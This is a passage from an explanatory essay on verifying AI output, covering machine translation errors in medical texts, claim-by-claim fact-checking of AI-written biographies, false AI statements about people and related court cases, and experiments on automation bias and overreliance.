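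The label "low-resource" is also too broad to predict whether a translation will be good. In the evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 out of 100 for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, slightly above the human translation. It scored 9.8 for Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human Maasai translation scored only 9.6 and the raters agreed very little, so the Maasai scores may reflect the raters as much as the translations.

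Translation accuracy is harder to measure in the languages where it is most doubtful, because bilingual experts are scarce. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports that models preserved the meaning of medical texts equally well in high- and low-resource languages. That conclusion is based on automatic measures of similarity, which the study used because they don't require a bilingual expert for each language. A translation that omits a "not" can be otherwise identical to a correct one, so a high average similarity is weak evidence that dangerous errors are rare.

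### An imperfect translation or none

These medical studies count errors that could cause harm, not injuries to patients. Ki and colleagues cite a case of actual harm outside medicine. Haaretz reported in 2017 that Israel arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them". Anyone who could read the original post could have corrected the mistake.

Refusing to use machine translation can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. US rules require a qualified person to review machine translations of critical medical texts, but according to Martos and colleagues, hospitals commonly wait several days for a professional translation. By then, the patient may be home with English instructions. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting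 in health care, cites evidence that patients understand more and follow instructions better with any language assistance than with improvised efforts.

Whether an unchecked translation is better than none depends on the error rate p, the benefit B of a correct section and the loss L from a wrong one. If the patient would otherwise understand nothing, the translation helps on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

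In the Seattle test, 138 of the 148 Spanish sections had no clinically important error and 10 did. The Spanish translation would therefore be worth having unless a wrong section did nearly 14 times as much harm as a correct one did good. In Somali, 12 sections had no such error and 136 did, so the translation would be worth having only if a correct section did more than 11 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. This comparison treats all the errors as equally serious, although some would only delay care. It also ignores the possibility that a patient who can't read the page will ask for help, while one with a fluent but wrong translation will follow it.

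The need to check a translation depends partly on how the reader uses it. An unchecked translation may be enough to tell a tenant that a letter is about moving out, and the tenant can then ask a bilingual person to confirm the date. A hospital can make this kind of check easier by printing the original English beside translated medication instructions, so that a pharmacist or relative who reads both languages can compare the doses before the patient takes the medicine.

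## Factual claims about people

A reader may need a separate source to check each claim in a paragraph about a person, whereas a pharmacist can check a translated dose against the original text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split short biographies by three early AI systems into single claims and found an average of 26 to 41 claims per biography, depending on the system. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

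### Nine claims in three sentences

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Ines Hallworth, an invented town councillor:

> Ines Hallworth was born in Leeds in 1974. She qualified as an architect in 2001 and has sat on Wexbourne town council since 2015. She left her last firm after falling out with a partner, and a colleague once privately accused her of bullying.

| Claims | What would settle them | Kind of check |
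|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds; born in 1974 | The birth register | Public record |
| Qualified as an architect; did so in 2001 | The professional register or her university | Public record |
| Sits on the council; has done so since 2015 | The council's election results | Public record |
| Left her last firm | Hallworth or the firm | Interview |
| Left because of a quarrel with a partner | Hallworth and the partner, who may disagree | Interview |
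| A colleague privately accused her of bullying | The accuser, if there is one | Nobody can disprove it |

Even public records take some work to check. The birth register may list two women called Ines Hallworth, and the architects' register may show that she is qualified but not when she qualified.

The accusation is much harder to check. Even if Hallworth denies it and ten colleagues say they never heard of it, an eleventh might have made it. Checking can also do harm, because a user who rings her old firm to ask about bullying spreads the claim to people who hadn't heard it.

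Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning. They suggest that widely reported facts come first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A user who confirms only Hallworth's birthplace has probably checked one of the claims least likely to be wrong.

### What a failed search proves

How much a user learns from finding nothing depends on how closely other people have followed the person's life. Take the claim that someone once went to prison, and a user who at first thinks it as likely to be true as false. Let r be the chance that a search would find a report of the sentence if the claim were true. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the claim is true becomes

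(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

For a head of state, r might be 0.99, since newspapers would hardly miss such a story, and the chance drops from 50% to 1%. For a local official like Hallworth, whose town has one small newspaper, r might be 0.6, which leaves a 29% chance. For a private person, r might be 0.05, which leaves a 49% chance. These values of r are invented, but they show why the same ten-minute search can clear a president but barely lower the chance for a private person.

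Models also make more mistakes about obscure people. In the test by Min and colleagues, Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the people mentioned most often in training text, but only 16% of its claims about those mentioned least. Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, so it didn't include private people. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct details about any one of them.

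The error rate p tends to rise as the person becomes more obscure, while the detection rate d falls. Both changes increase the uncaught error rate, p × (1 − q × d), where q is the share of outputs that users check.

### Scoring a biography claim by claim

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced, turned this kind of checking into a measurement. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each system for a biography. A model split each biography into claims and human workers corrected the split. Other workers then compared every relevant claim with English Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

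score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the biography

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, averaged 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, reached 71.5%.

Each biography cost about $4 to check, or roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work at the workers' pay of $15 to $25 an hour. The workers had one convenient source for everything, but someone checking Hallworth would need several sources and a few telephone calls.

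Even with the Wikipedia page open, some errors were hard to find. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a single sentence on Wikipedia, but identifying another seven required reading the whole page and noticing that it didn't mention something, such as a film an actress had supposedly appeared in.

To save money, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of the check, which looked up passages in Wikipedia and asked a model whether each claim was true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. They then used the automatic version to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

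An average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Labelling InstructGPT's claims by tossing a coin would have given an average of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human result. A developer comparing models can tolerate a few mistaken verdicts, but someone who wants to know whether Hallworth bullied a colleague needs the verdict on that claim to be right.

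According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE, an automated successor, also splits text into claims but looks for evidence with a search engine. It therefore isn't restricted to people with a Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared SAFE with a newer checker, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority view counted as correct. SAFE agreed with them 84.5% of the time and BAFE 89.3%, although SAFE ran five searches for each claim and BAFE only one. BAFE was also more than seven times cheaper and four times faster. At that level of agreement, BAFE would still misjudge about three claims in a biography containing 30.

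Other methods try to reduce the work further. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained a small model to extract the claims and judge them against retrieved evidence in a single pass. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual elements within each sentence, which avoids some of the splitting into separate claims.

Splitting seems to be the easier half of the job, though. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims a model had extracted and found only one that misstated the original text. Another 13 made no sense out of context, and users can't check a claim like "She left the firm" without knowing who "she" is.

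*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. FActScore would count both the bullying claim and a wrong birth date as unsupported. The four labels distinguish them, but the user still doesn't find out whether the bullying claim is true.

Like the translation score AskQE, FActScore counts a damaging error the same as any other, so Hallworth's biography would score 89% if the accusation were its only unsupported claim. FActScore also doesn't penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

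### People who share a name

A biography can be false even if every claim in it passes a check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a model's biography of Dick Hanley that gives his dates as 1936 to 1970. Wikipedia lists a swimmer named Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of the same name who died in 1970. The biography merges them into a man who never existed, but it scores 100% because both dates have a source.

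Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by about 4.6 people on average, and had several models write biographies from search results. Four openly available models often merged different people with the same name. ChatGPT made this mistake much less often.

The revised score is calculated by grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checking every claim in the group against that page alone. A biography of the explorer John Hemming dropped from 100% to 71% under the revised score because it had given him another man's physics degree.

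A user can do something similar by choosing a detail that identifies the right person, such as an employer, and rejecting any source that doesn't match it. This works for the explorer, who has a long public record. For Hallworth, the user may not know which of two women in the birth register is the councillor.

The models in that test are now old, and the mistake can take other forms. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a journalist who had long reported on court cases. ChatGPT confused him with the people he wrote about and falsely described him as a criminal. His name appeared beside those crimes, so a user who searched for both would have found many pages mentioning them together.

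### Error rates with and without search

OpenAI measures mistakes about people with PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) relayed figures of 16% wrong answers for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for o4-mini, and suggested that newer models might be getting worse.

OpenAI's o3 did better on these questions when it could search the web. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a report on the safety tests of a web-browsing system, gave new figures for o3 with browsing. It answered 96.6% of the questions correctly and 2.4% incorrectly. ChatGPT agent itself answered 94.3% correctly and 4.3% incorrectly. OpenAI notes that o3's earlier results came from tests without browsing.

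Error rates are similarly low for biographies. In 2025, OpenAI compared five models with browsing, including three GPT-5 models, and reported error rates of no more than 5.7% on FActScore's biography requests. The original ChatGPT's rate was 42% in 2023. The two evaluations used different graders, so the difference doesn't measure progress exactly, but it is too large to be mainly due to grading.

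These results are for people who have been written about online. PersonQA covers public facts, so a model that searches for an answer can usually find one. The low error rates don't apply to someone who is barely mentioned online and shares a name with another person.

More recent results are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives no PersonQA figure in its section on hallucinations. It instead reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test on conversations where users had flagged factual errors. Such a test starts from mistakes that somebody noticed, which don't include false statements about strangers that users believed.

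In PerplexityAI's 2023 biographies, sentences with citations were no more likely to be accurate than those without. Citations appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### Harm to someone who never sees the answer

A bad recipe usually affects the cook who follows it, and a lawyer who files invented court citations chose to use the chatbot, but Hallworth had no say in its use. She knows whether she fell out with her partner, but only the user sees the answer, and the user doesn't know whether it's true. As in the earlier example of a false claim about misconduct, the user also has little reason to spend an hour checking the answer to protect her reputation.

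According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, sales staff at the solar company Wolf River Electric noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had found a claim through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued the company.

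Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above ordinary search results. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the disputed claim. If the allegation is true, customers could have discovered the error by reading the linked pages, but customers had already left without doing so. The company would not have known about anyone who left because of the claim but didn't say so.

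### A Norwegian complaint about accuracy

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that he had murdered his children. The Decoder reports that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. This would have made the story more convincing to anyone who checked only those details.

The privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

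By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Heise also describes an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. A model has no single line of text that a developer can edit to correct a mistake.

Views differ on whether a model contains personal data at all. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that training turns text about people into abstract patterns, which are no longer information about any individual. Staufer would instead treat any fact about an identifiable person as personal data if someone can reliably recover it from the model. On the Hamburg view, Holmen would have trouble using the accuracy rule to demand a change to the model itself, even if he could object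 to what it wrote.

European regulators have achieved little through formal penalties so far. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI over the legal basis for training and other privacy failings. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. It also credits regulators with practical changes made without a fine, such as an opt-out from training.

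### Two courts on false statements

American and German courts have reached different results in defamation disputes. The American case began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT described a different one. Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in the real case, says in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that ChatGPT made him the defendant in a non-existent case about embezzling the foundation's money. He sued OpenAI on 5 June 2023.

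According to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a commentary on the case, the journalist recognised the error, read the actual complaint and didn't publish the claim. A Georgia court dismissed the suit on 19 May 2025. Two facts behind the decision were OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact.

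Walters's claim also failed on a separate ground. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge found he couldn't. A private person would not normally have to show actual malice.

The German case concerned a Munich publishing group. When someone typed the name of its online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered that there were signs of fraud and linked the group to other companies, though the group said it had no connection with them. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

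The publisher complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't handle the complaint at that email address and pointed to an online form. The publisher used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the injunction the publisher sought and held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026). The court reasoned that the overview was Google's own statement because it organised and evaluated the material and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The injunction carries a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the ruling wasn't final and that Google planned to appeal.

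*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision that took a different approach. It reads both to mean that a provider is in principle liable like an author when readers understand the AI's answer as the provider's own statement.

### Whether a warning should protect the company

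Google argued in Munich that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The Georgia case gives this argument some support. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT "repeatedly warned" the journalist about inaccurate information. The journalist caught the error by comparing the summary with the real complaint, so his readers never saw the falsehood. If companies were liable even in such cases, they might stop answering questions about people, and users would lose many correct answers along with the false ones.

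The Munich judges rejected Google's argument. A newspaper remains liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that readers can understand on its own. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to open every link. Google had also said that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that the company had offered no evidence for this.

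The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court found that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so the court didn't decide what effect a prominent warning would have. The court was also considering an injunction, which doesn't require proof of fault under the German rule it applied, while Walters had to prove fault.

noyb objects to warnings even when users can see them. In a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, it argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small note that all of it may be untrue. Holmen's position shows the difficulty. A warning on the screen might make a neighbour more sceptical, but it gives Holmen himself neither notice of the story nor any way to answer it.

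How much a warning can help also depends on the claim, because a warning raises q but doesn't change the detection rate d. Suppose a warning persuades every user to check. If d is 0.9, as it might be for a journalist with the lawsuit on his desk, users would catch 90% of errors. For a private accusation like the one against Hallworth, d might be 0.1, so users would still miss 90% of errors.

A warning is a reasonable defence when the user supplied the source, but a poor one when the system makes a damaging claim about a private person and no source exists. In the second case, the company is often better placed than the user to check. The Munich court pointed out that Google could compare an overview with the pages it drew on, and one such comparison protects every later reader.

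But a company can't investigate every sentence about every person, so the court considered a narrower duty that begins when someone reports a false statement. The court didn't have to decide whether that duty would be enough, because the publisher had reported the overview twice. Such a duty would help Hallworth only if she found out what the chatbot had written about her.

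## Whether people check: automation bias and overreliance

In its Munich defence, Google assumed that sensible users would follow the links under an AI Overview. A link protects people only if somebody opens it, and several of the errors described so far spread even though people could have checked them. Researchers cited papers that don't exist, and students cited a survey whose link led to a different paper. In the formula for the uncaught error rate, p × (1 − q × d), the checking rate q matters as much as the detection rate d. If users check one answer in ten, even a perfect check leaves 90% of the errors uncaught.

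### When deference is a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinicians. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a writer lets a spelling checker "correct" a friend's surname. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the aid didn't prompt them, as when a writer misses "form" where "from" should be because the checker didn't underline it.

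Overreliance is a broader term than automation bias, because people can rely on a system too much without ignoring any evidence. The tenant who acts on a mistranslated move-out date, for example, has no other evidence to compare with the translation.

Accepting an answer without checking can also be sensible, even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person had a good way of deciding whether to accept the answer, whatever the outcome.

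They illustrate the difference with a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, the person would make about one mistake by accepting every answer from the system and about 40,000 by always using their own. The one mistake counts as overreliance if reliance is judged by outcome, but as bad luck if it is judged by strategy, because accepting every answer was the right policy.

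A quick check can change that conclusion, but only if errors are common enough. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, a perfect check is worth one cent on this system, which is wrong one time in 100,000. On a system that is wrong one time in ten, the same check is worth $100. If it takes one minute, a person who skips it is relying on the system too much by either standard.

Most of the experiments below count how many wrong answers people accept. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and several measured only reliance. But people may accept a wrong answer because they didn't check it, or because they checked and missed the error. Counting accepted errors therefore gives a rough estimate of q × d without separating q from d.

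### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

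| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who could read a mammogram unaided, were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably helped. A comparison with radiologists who saw no suggestion would separate the two effects.

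Omission errors are harder to observe, because a person who overlooks something leaves no record of it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that the share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is unusually direct evidence that the readers searched less, and didn't just interpret what they saw differently.

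These effects may be larger or smaller in a hospital. In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI gave 14 false negatives and 14 false positives on 60 mammograms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often, and its radiologists would notice. In the other experiment, the radiologists saw suggestions that researchers had prepared, not output from a real product.

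### Experiments with faulty chatbots

Language models give fluent advice, often with reasons, which could make people more or less careful. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Checking that answer takes seconds, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

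In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 people answered such questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 had no AI, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

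The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have given them without advice. The 14-point drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it compares randomly assigned groups on the same kinds of question.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

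Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiment recorded people's answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who pasted in the answer.

Expertise gives only partial protection. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers showed one group suggestions without errors and the other group suggestions with clinically significant mistakes inserted. About 70% of the physicians in each group used the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it, but the course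 evidently didn't stop the mistakes from affecting the physicians' reasoning.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A user who can't check an answer can also stay safe by not acting on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still do this when a model offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in writing, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

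In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from it. This time people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. Whether people had asked for advice hardly mattered. In the fifth experiment, the answers appeared automatically, and people who weren't paid for accuracy declined 1% of the questions.

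Across the experiments that measured accuracy, excluding participants who were paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2%. The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given the model's answer instead of one they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

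A film buff could check the turtle's colour by finding a clip, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people did this or relied on memory or a guess. Their results show how readily people commit to an answer once they see one.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

When a model is usually right, following it is usually sensible, so an observer can't tell blind acceptance from good judgment. Researchers therefore make some advice wrong on purpose and decide at random who gets it, which lets them measure how much harm the wrong advice does.

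These experiments can't show how often that harm occurs in ordinary use, which depends on how often the model is wrong. The figures from Shaw and Nave give a sense of this. If the chatbot had been right in a share a of cases, and people had reacted to its answers in the same way, their accuracy would have been

71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

This equals 45.8%, the score without AI, when a is about 36%. Access to the chatbot would therefore have improved people's results on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Following it uncritically might have been a reasonable strategy, even though the experiment recorded many of the resulting answers as failures.

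The questions also differ from the ones people usually ask. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details because models get them wrong. The newer models they tried, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much. It probably would, since reliable advice is a better reason to answer, but then answering would usually be the right decision.

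Participants may also care less about a laboratory puzzle than about their own work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. Researchers could do little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and which came from doctors who didn't. The doctors apparently hadn't copied the chatbot wholesale, but that doesn't prove they checked its assessments, because they may have ignored them or already agreed with them.

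In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered cases first alone and then with a model's help, which gave 736 pairs of answers. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

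Physicians in that study followed the model's advice more often when it came with a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Those who had been wrong took up correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Those who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. The study grouped answers by whether they had a citation, so other differences between the answers may explain some of this. Still, citations are supposed to make checking easier, but the physicians seem to have treated the presence of one as a reason to believe the answer.

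### Whether people weigh the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one, rather than a built-in weakness of human thinking, as some researchers hold. In their account, a person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort but risks an error. People pick the option whose benefits best justify the effort and risk, so they should verify more when checking gets easier or when a right answer matters more. Few people, for instance, send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email without reading it.

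This would explain why many earlier experiments unexpectedly found that adding explanations to an AI's answers didn't help people catch more errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in those experiments the explanation often took about as much effort to check as the task itself. One experiment asked people to estimate the calories in a photographed meal and gave them the AI's estimate for each ingredient as an explanation. Someone who can't judge the calories in a meal can't easily check the estimates for its ingredients.

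They tested the account with mazes, the task that Fok and Weld later used to explain one-sided checks. Participants looked for the right exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the first study, with 340 participants, explanations made no difference to overreliance when the maze was easy. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice.

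Two further studies varied how easy the explanations were to follow, and easier ones reduced overreliance more. A fourth study, with 114 people, offered different amounts of money for a correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was larger. In a fifth, people were willing to give up more money for an explanation when the maze was difficult and when the explanation was easy to understand.

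These studies varied c and L in the earlier rule (check when c < p × d × L), and people responded in the direction the rule predicts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites similar evidence that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

Fok and Weld's survey of 29 experimental results on AI explanations supports the same view. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed such a benefit that was clearly due to the explanation. But one of the five is the maze experiment, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published.

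Explanations can also help people substantially while leaving most of the AI's errors uncorrected. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several aids on questions from the US law-school admission test, using an AI that was right 60% of the time. Explanations written by a language model worked best. People who saw them accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. A written argument about a logic question is harder to check than a line through a maze, because the reader has to follow every step and a persuasive wrong step looks much like a right one.

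People were also more careful about the film questions when money was at stake. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". These participants asked for advice less often. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, they asked an average of 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 for people who weren't paid, and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%.

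That is still far below the 41% that paid participants declined when they had no AI. In a 2000 experiment that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar benefit from accountability. People responsible for accuracy made fewer commission errors with an automated aid.

The film payments didn't come close to removing the problem. When the model's answers appeared automatically, paid participants got 14% of the questions right and declined 7%, so they got about 79% wrong. They lost about 39 cents on average over six questions, although they could have avoided any loss by declining them all. Paid participants without AI lost only about 4 cents.

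This apparent irrationality may only reflect a false belief. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to AI reported an average of 73.5 out of 100. They may have weighed the possible gains and losses sensibly while badly underestimating p, the chance that the answer was wrong.

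### Cheap checks that nobody makes

The cost-benefit account explains less well why people skip quick checks that protect against a serious loss. Court filings are the best-known example. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers can look up a decision in a legal database in about a minute.

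Suppose a lawyer thinks that one citation in a hundred is invented and that filing an invented one would cost $5,000. A search that reliably exposes invented cases is worth $50 per citation. At $300 an hour, a one-minute search costs $5, so the lawyer should check every citation, even without counting embarrassment or harm to the client.

One of the lawyers told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could make up cases. If he thought p was zero, checking would not have seemed worthwhile. But he did check one of the cases, using a method with a very low detection rate: he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes.

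His explanation reconciles his behavior with the cost-benefit account, but it also makes the account harder to test, because almost any failure to check can be explained by supposing that the person thought errors were rare. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by changing how much effort checking took. Nobody controls what a lawyer facing a deadline believes about errors, but after so much publicity about invented cases, fewer lawyers can plausibly say they didn't know that AI can invent them.

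The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and similar material. It shows that the problem continued after *Mata*, but not how often people check what a chatbot gives them. It omits inventions that no judge or opponent noticed, those that a lawyer withdrew before a ruling, and everyone who looked up a chatbot's cases and removed the false ones. Without knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, we also can't tell whether the failures are one in ten or one in ten thousand.

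The count can also rise without lawyers becoming more careless, if more of them use chatbots, opponents search harder for invented cases, or judges mention such cases more often in their decisions. Better models tend to lower the count because they now rarely invent references.

Yin's audit of scientific references has a clearer denominator because it covered real references as well as invented ones. But it too found only the false references that remained after some authors had checked. The number the models originally produced is unknown, so the audit can't be used to calculate what share the authors caught.

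Surveys could in principle fill this gap by asking people how often they check, but researchers would have to interpret the answers cautiously. "Checking" might mean opening a source to one person and rereading the answer to another. People are also poor judges of their own work with AI. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Someone who reread ten answers might honestly report having checked all ten, even if rereading could not have revealed the errors.

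### Why people check less as a system proves reliable

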